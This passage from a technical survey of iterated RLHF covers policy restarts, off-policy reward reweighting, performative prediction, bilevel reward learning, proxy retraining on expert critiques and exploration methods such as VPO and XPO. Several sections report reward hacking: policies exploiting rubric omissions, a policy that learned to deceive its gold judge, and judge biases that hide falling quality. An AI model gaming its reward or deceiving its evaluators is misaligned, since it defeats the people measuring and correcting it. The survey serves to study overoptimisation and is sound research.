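Results improved in every round when training restarted from the original policy. When training instead continued from the latest policy, to keep the progress from earlier rounds, the policies overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. The method of sampling comparisons was the same in both cases.

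Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. The earlier two-answer example shows how this slows recovery. Answer A has a true score of 0.8 and answer B has 0.4. If the policy gives A with probability p, the policy gradient is

p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.4).

The gradient is 0.1 when p is 50% but only 0.0004 when p is 0.1%, so training would start 250 times more slowly from 0.1% even if the new reward model were perfect. The new comparisons would also contain very little information, because only about 2 pairs in 1,000 would include both answers. In the rest, the judge would see the same answer twice.

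Starting partway between the beginning and end of the previous round reduced the problem. The average gold score then rose steadily, and more so with the larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised badly still failed to recover. The team expects this method might catch up after more rounds. Restarting from the original policy is safer, but each round has to repeat the earlier progress.

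Christiano and colleagues had taken precautions against the same problem. Before training a policy on an Atari game, they trained the reward model on the first comparisons, to reduce the chance that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained one. In the robotics tasks, they added a bonus for varied actions, because the policy has to keep exploring when its reward function changes.

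### Reweighting old comparisons

Each round of the loop needs new judgements. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get some of the benefit of retraining without collecting new judgements. They point out that when a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, its best fit depends on which outputs it is fitted to, like the straight line in the example about length. Ordinary RLHF can therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data from the original policy.

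Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but to give more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a comparison between answers a and b is

π(a)π(b) / (π₀(a)π₀(b)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write a and twice as likely to write b, the comparison counts six times. With enough data, the result is as good as a reward model fitted to comparisons from the current policy.

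The number of comparisons needed can be very large. The proven limit on the reward model's extra loss is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same limit takes about 100 times as many comparisons. To avoid erratic results, the team raised the weights to the power 0.001, which made them much more even. This turns a weight of 100 million into 1.02, so the reweighting in their language experiments was very mild.

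The new method retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, each time replacing the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the policy's answers against reference answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, 71.4% with two stages of the new method and 73.6% with three, averaged over three seeds. The gains were smaller on a chatbot task, where one model's win rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

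A further test on the summaries suggests that the reweighting was not the main cause:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone produced 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage method. These figures come from one seed, and the remaining 1.1 points are within the usual variation between seeds. Ackermann and colleagues also tried weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO, which helped but did not match the full method. They claim only that their correction removes one reason why RLHF may fail to converge to the optimal policy.

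*DIAL*, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), also starts from a reward model trained on old comparisons and keeps adapting it to the current policy's responses during PPO. In the paper's experiments, this sped up training and improved the true reward on a separate test set. Neither method can show how judges would rate a kind of answer they have never seen.

### When repeated retraining settles

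A developer who does collect new judgements needs to know whether repeated retraining will converge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF has the same structure, because the reward model shapes the policy and the policy determines which outputs the judges compare.

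Let D(θ) be the data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data from the previous model:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t).

A model is stable if retraining it on its own data gives the same model back. A stable reward model would be the best fit to the outputs of the policy trained on it, so the policy would not have moved beyond the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

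ε < γ/H.

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the furthest the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must have an upward curvature of at least γ everywhere. H limits how quickly the loss gradient changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εH/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

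Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise gives no guarantee for repeated retraining if any of the conditions fails.

Wolf and colleagues expect the sensitivity condition to fail in RLHF, since a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49 until retraining swaps the scores. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy's probability of giving the first answer falls from 55% to 45%. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the value they used, it falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. A stronger KL penalty therefore helps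 the loop settle, but also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

The curvature condition is also a problem, because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks better, since networks with different weights can make the same predictions. But in the example with two answers, a tiny change in the predictions reversed the policy.

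Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the early restrictions on how models influence data "patently false in practice". They avoid these restrictions by choosing at random between several models for each prediction. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, a developer could toss a coin to choose between predicting 0.5 and 0.499. Half of the outcomes would then be 0 and half 1. The best single prediction for such data is 0.5, so retraining could hardly improve on the mixture.

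If the loss is convex, their algorithm can find a stable mixture of models however the data changes in response to the deployed models. The number of models the developer has to deploy is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. That could be practical for a small model, but a reward model with 70 million parameters might need tens of millions of deployments.

### A settled loop can still miss the optimum

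An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event will happen with probability 0.5 + θX. The prediction affects the event, whose true probability is

0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX.

The best fit to data from the old model is 0.2 + 0.2 × (old θ). Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and converges to 0.25. The average squared error of each model on its own data is

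0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²,

which is 0.1875 at θ = 0.25 but lower, 0.1833, at θ = 1/3. Retraining stops too early because each round treats the data as fixed. It ignores the fact that a larger θ would make the events themselves easier to predict.

In this example, the loss is only slightly higher than it could be, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model is close to an optimal one if the data responds weakly enough to the model. But "optimal" here means most accurate on the data that results from using the model. In RLHF, a reward model can be accurate on everything the policy writes even if the policy is poor.

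In the earlier example, answers A and B have true scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives A a score of 0.2. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.02, the optimal policy gives A only once in about 22,000 outputs. A round of 1,000 comparisons then has a 9% chance of including A. Otherwise, every comparison is between B and B, and the reward model's error is not corrected. The loop appears to have settled, but with a true reward of 0.4 when 0.8 was possible. Methods with regret guarantees avoid this by deliberately sampling answers that the policy would rarely give.

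### Accounting for the data that a reward model will produce

Ordinary retraining ignores the effect of the reward model on future data. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, include it by writing RLHF as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The inner problem trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score. The outer problem adjusts the reward model's parameters ν to maximise

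the average of log P_ν(the judge's choice) over pairs of outputs from the policy trained on ν,

where P_ν is the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. Standard reward-model training also maximises this kind of average, but it treats the pairs as given. In the bilevel version, the gradient has an extra term for how a change in ν would change the trained policy, and with it the pairs that the judges see. In the example with the feature X, the slope at θ = 0.25 is zero if the data is fixed, but −0.1 if the data's response is included. Following the full slope leads to the better value of 1/3.

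Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the outer problem, with the average squared gradient falling in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The proof assumes exact derivatives and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition for the policy's reward, under which every stationary point of policy training is a global optimum. The extra term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every policy parameter. For a policy of 410 million parameters, this matrix would have about 170 quadrillion entries.

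They tested the method on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button, with simulated teachers in place of people. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods and came close to matching training on the true reward. It also learned to open the door in a test where one earlier method got stuck.

*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that the PL condition can fail even for a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability. Its proof uses a sufficiently strong KL penalty, together with conditions on the initial network, to ensure that the policy's objective has a suitable shape near the reference policy. The method uses only first derivatives and needs roughly 1/e² samples to bring the expected squared gradient down to a small value e, compared with 1/e³ for an earlier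 method. Making the gradient ten times smaller therefore takes about 10,000 times as many samples, rather than a million times. The result is still only a stationary point of the outer problem, and the policy is only known to be the best one near the reference policy.

Even the global optimum of this outer problem may not give the highest true reward, because the outer problem measures how predictable the judges' choices are. Suppose a robot can take a safe route, which always has a true reward of 5, or a risky one, which has a reward of 8 or 0 with equal probability. The safe route has the higher average reward, 5 compared with 4. But if the robot always takes it, every comparison is between two equally good results, so the judge chooses at random and no reward model can get the average loss (minus the average log-probability) below 0.69.

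If a reward model instead scores the two risky results correctly but gives the safe route only 3, the trained policy takes the risky route. Half of the comparisons are then between an 8 and a 0, so they are easy to predict, and the average loss falls to 0.35. The outer problem therefore favours the reward model that is wrong about the safe route, and the policy gets an average reward of 4 instead of 5.

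## Retraining on written feedback from an expert

When a judge picks the better of two outputs, the choice carries at most one bit of information, however long the judge spent reading. An expert could also explain what is wrong with an output, and the developer could use the explanation to correct the proxy. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this with a loop that resembles iterated RLHF but replaces pairwise preferences with written critiques and scores:

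1. Train the policy against the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's average score for the policy's outputs starts to fall.
3. Collect the expert's written feedback on a sample of the latest outputs.
4. Update the proxy with this feedback and continue training.

They give no convergence proof, so the evidence for the loop comes entirely from experiments.

### Two tasks and a simulated expert

In one setting, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions and small enough for one researcher to finish in about a week.

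Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert for the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique, reasoned about what score the output deserved, and then gave a score from 0 to 100. For the plans, a score of 50 corresponded to the work of a median alignment researcher. The proxy was a weaker language model that graded outputs in the same way. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty in the story setting, so preventing overoptimisation there depended mainly on corrections to the proxy.

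They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(expert score after training on the proxy − starting score) / (expert score after training on the expert − starting score).

If the policy starts at 40, reaches 60 when the expert scores its outputs directly, and reaches 56 with the proxy, it has recovered 80% of the gap. Ye and Benton cut the reference run short, so recovering 100% means matching a run that may still have been some way from the optimum.

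| Setting | How the proxy changed | Expert samples compared with direct training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | No correction | None used for correction | 8% |
| Stories | New prompts | Up to 50 times fewer | Up to 35% |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, less data | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, most data | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Plans | No correction | None used for correction | 39% |
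| Plans | New prompts | 30 times fewer | Up to 35% |
| Plans | Fine-tuning | 10 times fewer | 100% |

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Runs on the same data with different random seeds varied noticeably, although the differences between methods were larger.

### Changing the proxy's prompt

The easiest way to use the feedback is to put it in the proxy's instructions without changing its weights. Ye and Benton did this in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote a rubric (a list of weighted grading criteria). It read outputs that both the proxy and the expert had graded, looked for systematic differences between their grades, and turned its findings into a new grading prompt. It focused on what made one output better than another, because the training algorithm uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. In the second, they showed the proxy examples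 of the expert's grading.

For the stories, these methods recovered about four times as much of the gap as the uncorrected proxy. Almost all the benefit came from the first update, and later rounds of feedback did not help. For the plans, new prompts generally did no better than the original one. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

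A rubric also leaves things out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy beat its starting model when a strong grader applied the rubric, but lost to it when similar graders judged the answers as a whole. A policy can satisfy every listed criterion while becoming less accurate, less relevant or more long-winded. The developer can add the missing criterion in the next round, but the policy may then exploit another omission.

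Ye and Benton also tried choosing samples for feedback by disagreement, but this method helped no more reliably than it had for Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

### The cost of detecting overoptimisation

To know when to stop, the developer has to ask the expert. Ye and Benton used 100 expert-scored samples for each check, and these checks took up most of the expert budget for the prompt-based methods.

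In the story task, each training step used 8 prompts with 8 stories each, so direct training would need 64 expert scores per step. A method that uses 50 times fewer would average about 1.3 per step. A single check of 100 samples would then use all the expert scores available for 78 steps, before counting any feedback the expert writes for the proxy.

Smaller checks would often miss the turning point. Suppose the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across stories. The average of 100 scores then has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the true average fell by 1 point between two checks, the measured average would still rise 24% of the time. Halving these standard errors would take 400 scores per check.

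*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes checking the policy every 20 steps by grading it with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. The stronger judge may also be biased, but a constant bias shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it can't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. This argument doesn't cover a bias that grows as the policy changes. If the stronger judge increasingly overrates what the policy has learned to write, both judges' scores can rise while quality falls.

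### Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's grading

Ye and Benton got much better results by changing the proxy's weights. They trained it to reproduce the expert's whole grading text, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score. After a fixed number of training steps, they collected more grading text on the policy's latest outputs and fine-tuned the proxy again.

| Setting | Initial samples | Steps per round | New samples per round | Gap recovered |
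|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

In the ultra-light version, the policy wrote 32,000 stories per round, and the expert graded about one new story for every 21 of these. The two lighter versions fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton used the same training settings across experiments and think that tuning them might have prevented the instability.

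The large initial batch was necessary because, in the story setting, fine-tuning on a small number of samples made the proxy agree less with the expert than it had before fine-tuning. Agreement rose above the original level only after somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples and several passes through them. If a human expert took 20 minutes to write each critique, 3,000 critiques would take 1,000 hours. A project that could collect only a few hundred would have to rely on prompts and accept a much smaller gain.

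People may find it easier to explain their opinion than to give consistent scores out of 100. To test whether critiques are enough, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story without the score, and had it write its own grading text. They discarded any text that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the proxy on the rest so that it learned to grade this way without seeing a critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when the proxy had also seen the expert's scores.

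### Why scores alone were not enough

In another test, the proxy learned to predict only the expert's numerical score. It had as much data as the heavy version, but the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps in every round. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again on the policy's current stories, but the agreement collapsed after a few hundred steps. A proxy can therefore be accurate after each update and still be poor to train on, if it is not also accurate on what the policy will write next.

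This proxy also scored without writing a critique, so the comparison does not show whether the benefit comes from learning the expert's reasons or simply from reasoning before scoring. The nearest independent experiment, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate the two. It trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then froze them. Policies trained on judges that gave only a score showed the usual overoptimisation, even when the judges had rubrics written by the gold judge. Policies trained on judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning reached very high gold scores. Training judges to reason their way to the right score, without learning from the gold judge's reasoning, was not an adequate substitute.

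This may explain why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite, that verdict-only judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges. Their gold judge gave verdicts without reasons, so their reasoning judges could learn only from whether each verdict was right. A judge trained this way can reach correct verdicts through reasoning that fails on new kinds of story. They also found that further training raised one judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version trained a worse policy.

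Because human critiques are scarce, *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a separate model on a small number of them. That model then checks the critiques that a judge writes for ordinary preference data. The method improved results on seven reward-model benchmarks. But benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts how a judge will perform in training, as the two versions of Raychev and colleagues' judge show.

### Agreement that fades during training

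Ye and Benton looked for a way to predict whether a proxy would hold up before training on it. They used the advantage of an output, which is how far its score lies above the average for the same prompt. If a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to that probability and to the proxy's advantage, then

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage),

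where η is the step size and the average is over the policy's outputs. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write three stories. The expert scores them 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy scores them 70, 80 and 60. The proxy's advantages are 0, 10 and −10, so the average is (0 + 500 − 400)/3, or about 33. Since this is positive, a small step should raise the expert's score, even though the proxy has picked the wrong story as the best.

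The advantage correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's advantages within each prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example it is 0.5. Comparing outputs only within each prompt avoids distortion when a grader scores all stories on one topic higher.

Among proxies built by similar methods, those with a higher correlation generally worked better. But the correlation fell during optimisation, fastest for the proxies that were easiest to overoptimise, and updates did not fully restore it. With Haiku 4.5, overoptimisation was more sudden and additional updates often barely raised the correlation. A positive correlation also did not guarantee progress, since the expert's score fell in some later rounds while the correlation was still positive.

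The formula describes only a very small step, and the three-answer example showed how badly a highly correlated proxy can mislead a policy that moves further. When Ye and Benton added up the formula's predictions over a whole run, the predicted score was too optimistic and mostly rose even while the expert's actual score was falling. A possible reason is that scores can fall much faster than they rise, for example when a policy becomes incoherent, invents facts or writes at excessive length. Measuring the correlation with little noise also takes about 1,000 samples, ten times as many as a check for overoptimisation.

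To test how much the updates had improved the proxy, Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch on each of the fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds of the story task. Near the starting policy, the proxies all agreed with the expert about equally well, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed with the expert better. Training on the second- or third-round proxy recovered the whole gap, but training on the first-round proxy, which had been fine-tuned only on the starting policy's stories, did not.

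A test on the starting policy's outputs would therefore have missed the difference that mattered. The result also suggests that a proxy can work for a whole run without updates if the feedback it learned from already covers the outputs the policy will produce during training. The later proxies had probably also learned from more feedback in total, so part of their advantage may come from quantity.

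### A model in place of the expert

A human expert might be less predictable than a model following a fixed prompt. To build TASTE, a benchmark for judging research proposals, Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and kept only the pairs on which the ratings agreed well. A proxy trained on feedback from several such researchers would have to learn from contradictory critiques, so it could need more samples. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their expert model simplifies real expert preferences, even though its feedback varied considerably.

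The expert's score can also rise for the wrong reasons. The high-scoring policies that Liu and colleagues measured had learned to deceive the gold judge, so a high score from a stronger model did not mean that the answers were good. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line when its rating peaked. Checks by the same expert model would not catch a fault that the model fails to penalise.

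Having people judge the final outputs could resolve some of this uncertainty. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to write research plans, which the initial model graded against rubrics. Human judges then evaluated the results in an extensive study. A similar study of Ye and Benton's stories and plans could show whether people also prefer the outputs that recovered the gap.

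## Retraining with deliberate exploration

An expert can comment only on outputs that the policy has produced. If the reward model scores an answer too low and the policy never gives that answer, the expert's critiques and comparisons won't correct the error. Exploration methods address this by making the policy try answers whose quality is uncertain. For some of these methods, average regret provably goes to zero, which means they approach a global optimum, though this is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The proofs can also require an enormous number of rounds.

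### How a loop stops testing its own mistake

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and their true rewards are 0.5 and 1. Judges compare A with B 20 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B has a 62% chance of winning each comparison and a 9% chance of winning 9 or fewer in total. If it wins exactly 9, the best-fitting reward model scores B 0.2 below A, for example 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A.

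With a KL coefficient β of 0.02, retraining then settles on A, the worse answer, as in the earlier example of a loop that missed the optimum. The policy gives B only about once in 22,000 answers. At five minutes per judgement, the developer pays for over 900 hours of judging to get one comparison of A with B, and A still has a 38% chance of winning it.

A weaker penalty makes B exponentially rarer:

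| β | How often the policy gives B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% of answers |
| 0.05 | 1.8% of answers |
| 0.02 | Once in 22,000 answers |
| 0.01 | Once in 485 million answers |

Small coefficients are normal in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, although its rewards may have been on a different scale.

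Xie, Foster and colleagues proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that this can happen to online DPO, which repeatedly applies DPO to comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two answers in which the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With a fixed positive probability, every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalised value. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02, 134,000 for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. Judges see fresh outputs from the policy in every round, so on-policy data alone does not solve the problem.

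### Optimism about uncertain answers

Twenty comparisons are weak evidence. The mistaken reward model makes the 20 verdicts only 3.4 times as probable as the true rewards do, so giving up on B would be premature. An optimistic method looks for a policy that would do well under some reward function the data has not ruled out. GP-UCB does this with error bars, but reliable error bars are very hard to calculate for a large neural network.

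Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build the optimism into the fitting of the reward model instead. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimises

fitting loss(r) − α × J*(r).

The fitting loss is the one used in ordinary reward-model training. J*(r) is the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Adding a positive constant to every score would raise J*(r) without changing the fitting loss, so VPO requires the scores to average zero over answers from a fixed calibration policy.

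In the example, let the calibration policy always give A, so that A's score is zero, and let α = 3.

| Score of B | Fitting loss | J*(r) | VPO objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 13.76 | −0.01 | 13.80 |
| 0 | 13.86 | 0 | 13.86 |
| 0.41 | 14.68 | 0.39 | 13.50 |
| 0.50 (the truth) | 14.98 | 0.49 | 13.52 |

Ordinary fitting picks −0.20, which has the lowest fitting loss. VPO picks 0.41, and the policy switches to giving B almost every time.

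Otherwise, VPO follows the loop of iterated RLHF, with one new comparison of the current policy's answers in each round. Mei and colleagues show that refitting the reward model and retraining the policy reduce to adding one term to the DPO loss, αβ times the average log-probability of the calibration policy's answers. Training then makes those answers less likely, without a separate reward model or error bars. Reversing the sign of the added term gives a pessimistic method for fixed datasets.

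### What VPO guarantees

The regret theorem for VPO assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that all rewards lie between −C and C. With high probability, regret after T rounds is then at most about

e^(2C + C/β) × √(κdT),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here κ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the calibration and reference policies give to the same answer. The reasoning is similar to that for GP-UCB. Because the fit is optimistic, most of a large shortfall must come from overrating the current policy's answers. That is possible only if those answers combine the features in a way that the data has barely tested, which can happen only a limited number of times with d features.

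The average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, so the policies approach the optimum of the penalised objective. But the exponential factor can make the bound useless. With C = 1, β = 0.1, κ = 1 and ten features, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about 26 trillion rounds. With β = 0.02, the exponential factor alone is about 4 × 10²².

Part of this factor arises because judges almost always prefer an answer that is far better than the other, which makes it hard to estimate the exact difference from their verdicts. The C/β part arises because VPO compares only the current policy's answers with each other, and that policy may rarely give the answers that the calibration policy gives.

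Changing the example shows the harm this can do. Suppose B's true reward is 0.2 instead of 1, and B again wins 9 of the 20 comparisons. VPO still scores B 0.41 above A, so the policy switches to B. The policy then gives A only about once in 640 million answers, so almost every new comparison is of B with itself. These comparisons don't affect the fit, so VPO continues to score B too high.

Li and Yan proved that VPO can stall in this way. In their example with three answers, VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the optimum for about ½e^(R/β) rounds, where R is the highest reward the model allows. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

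### Choosing which answers to compare

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds a similar bonus to DPO but compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. In the example, about half the comparisons would then be between A and B, and the judges would soon reveal which is better. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO reaches a nearly optimal policy even if the initial model covers good answers poorly, as long as the problem is not too hard to explore. The proof applies to a general class of policies and to tasks with many steps, and unlike VPO's guarantee, XPO's does not depend exponentially on 1/β.

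Comparing with the reference policy has its own weakness, which Li and Yan show in another example. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a bad answer worth 0, and there are two good answers worth 10 and 8. The best answer loses to the bad one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second-best about once in 3,000, so it would take thousands of judgements to tell the two good answers apart. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time. If the reference policy gives each good answer less than once in 11,000 outputs, this way of sampling has at least a 1 in 64 chance of staying measurably below the optimum for 11,000 rounds. This delay grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

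Li and Yan's remedy is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to use the latest policy for calibration. As the policy improves, so do the answers it competes against. They prove that regret grows no faster than

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a factor that is polynomial in the other quantities, such as the reward range. The exponent is 0.505 for β = 0.02 and 0.667 for β = 1, compared with 0.5 for VPO. They conjecture that this slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factor. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph that Li and Yan co-wrote, trace it to the trade-off between raising the reward and staying close to the reference policy.

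The theorem covers only a problem with no prompts and a finite list of answers, and its bound contains the square of the number of answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. For language models, the bound is therefore still impossibly large, like the one it replaces, unless someone extends the theorem to rewards that generalise between answers.

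Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, had earlier analysed exploration under the KL penalty. They argued that existing RLHF methods need comparisons covering the whole space of prompts and responses, which is extremely hard to achieve. Their approach pairs a main policy with an "enhancer", which explores using variants of the main policy. They give guarantees for a finite number of comparisons, whether the data is fixed in advance, collected during training or both.

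| Method | Assumption about rewards | Answers compared | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy with enhancer (2023) | Weighted sum of known features, between 0 and 1 | Main policy and enhancer | Finite-sample bounds |
| VPO (2024) | Weighted sum of known features | Both from the current policy | Regret of order √T, but exponential in the reward range and 1/β |
| XPO (2024) | Representable by a general class of policies | Current and reference policies | Nearly optimal policy, with no exponential dependence on 1/β |
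| Li and Yan's method (2025) | Separate reward for each answer, no prompts | Current and previous policies | Slightly faster-growing regret, polynomial in the reward range |

Later methods vary the bonus. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) bases it on counts and proves regret of order √T for rewards that are weighted sums of features. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses an explicit uncertainty bonus and extends optimism to penalties other than the KL divergence. Like Li and Yan's method, it compares answers from the current and previous policies.

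### The optimum of the penalised objective

These regret bounds measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy with zero regret can still fall short of the highest possible reward. In the original example, with rewards of 0.5 and 1, the policy that maximises this penalised reward at β = 0.02 almost always gives B and loses almost no reward. At β = 1, it gives B only 62% of the time, and its average reward is 0.81.

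The loss can be larger when the reference policy rarely gives the best answer. A policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of β × log(1/π₀), where π₀ is the answer's probability under the reference policy. For a 100-token answer in which each token had a 50% probability, the penalty is 69β, or about 1.4 for β = 0.02. If the best answer is only 1 point better than an ordinary one, the penalty outweighs the gain. Xie and colleagues point out that a small enough β makes the penalised and unpenalised goals nearly the same. But reducing β also slows passive exploration and increases VPO's bound.

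The penalty does have one mathematical advantage, which is that small reward errors do much less harm. A policy π falls short of the best penalised value by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal penalised policy. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model rates one higher by e. The shortfall from optimising against this reward model is at most e²/(8β), so halving the error quarters this limit.

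This is how regret can grow only logarithmically. If the error in round t is 1/√t and β = 0.1, the shortfalls over 10,000 rounds add up to at most 12. If each shortfall were as large as the error, the total would be 199. Another 990,000 rounds would add about 6 to the first total and 1,800 to the second. The calculation depends on the error shrinking steadily, which requires informative comparisons. While the policy gives B once in 22,000 answers, the error in B's score hardly shrinks.

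### Testing the assumptions

The proofs assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. Suppose the features record only an answer's length and tone, and answers A and B match on both. Every reward model must then score them equally. The policy gives each answer half the time and loses about a quarter of a point in every round, however many comparisons the developer collects. Bogunovic and Krause found the same kind of permanent loss for misspecified models in Bayesian optimisation. A large network can represent many more reward functions, but it needs more data to rule out the wrong ones.

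The Bradley-Terry assumption rules out cyclic preferences and ties the size of a reward difference to how consistently judges choose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Xiong and colleagues assume, judges should prefer the worst answer to the best one in 27% of comparisons, which is implausible when the best is excellent and the worst is gibberish. If judges get such comparisons right 99.9% of the time, the rewards must span at least 6.9 points. The factor e^(2C) in VPO's bound is then about 1,000, which can make the guarantee much weaker.

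The number of features, d, measures how complex the problem is. Even without the exponential factor, bringing √(d/T) down to 0.1 with 4,096 features takes about 410,000 comparisons. If one answer's reward gives no information about another's, as in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, every answer needs its own feature, and exploration amounts to trying the answers one at a time.

The theory also assumes that the developer solves each optimisation problem exactly. VPO's objective in the example has a local minimum near −0.20 and a global minimum at 0.41. Gradient descent that starts from the mistaken fit stays near −0.20, because slightly raising B's score gains almost nothing when the policy almost never gives B. If training starts from the reference policy, where the scores are equal, it moves towards 0.41. This is another possible reason to restart from the original policy in each round,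 which Wolf and colleagues found most reliable in iterated RLHF.

### Experiments with language models

Mei and colleagues first tested VPO on artificial problems with known rewards. Averaged over 50 runs, it had lower long-run regret than ordinary fitting when α was well chosen, but slightly higher regret over the first 100 rounds. The coefficient β was 1 in one problem and 5 in the other. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty limits the change in the ratio between two answers' probabilities to a factor of 2.7, so the policy keeps trying every answer even without deliberate exploration. The tests therefore don't cover the conditions where passive exploration fails worst.

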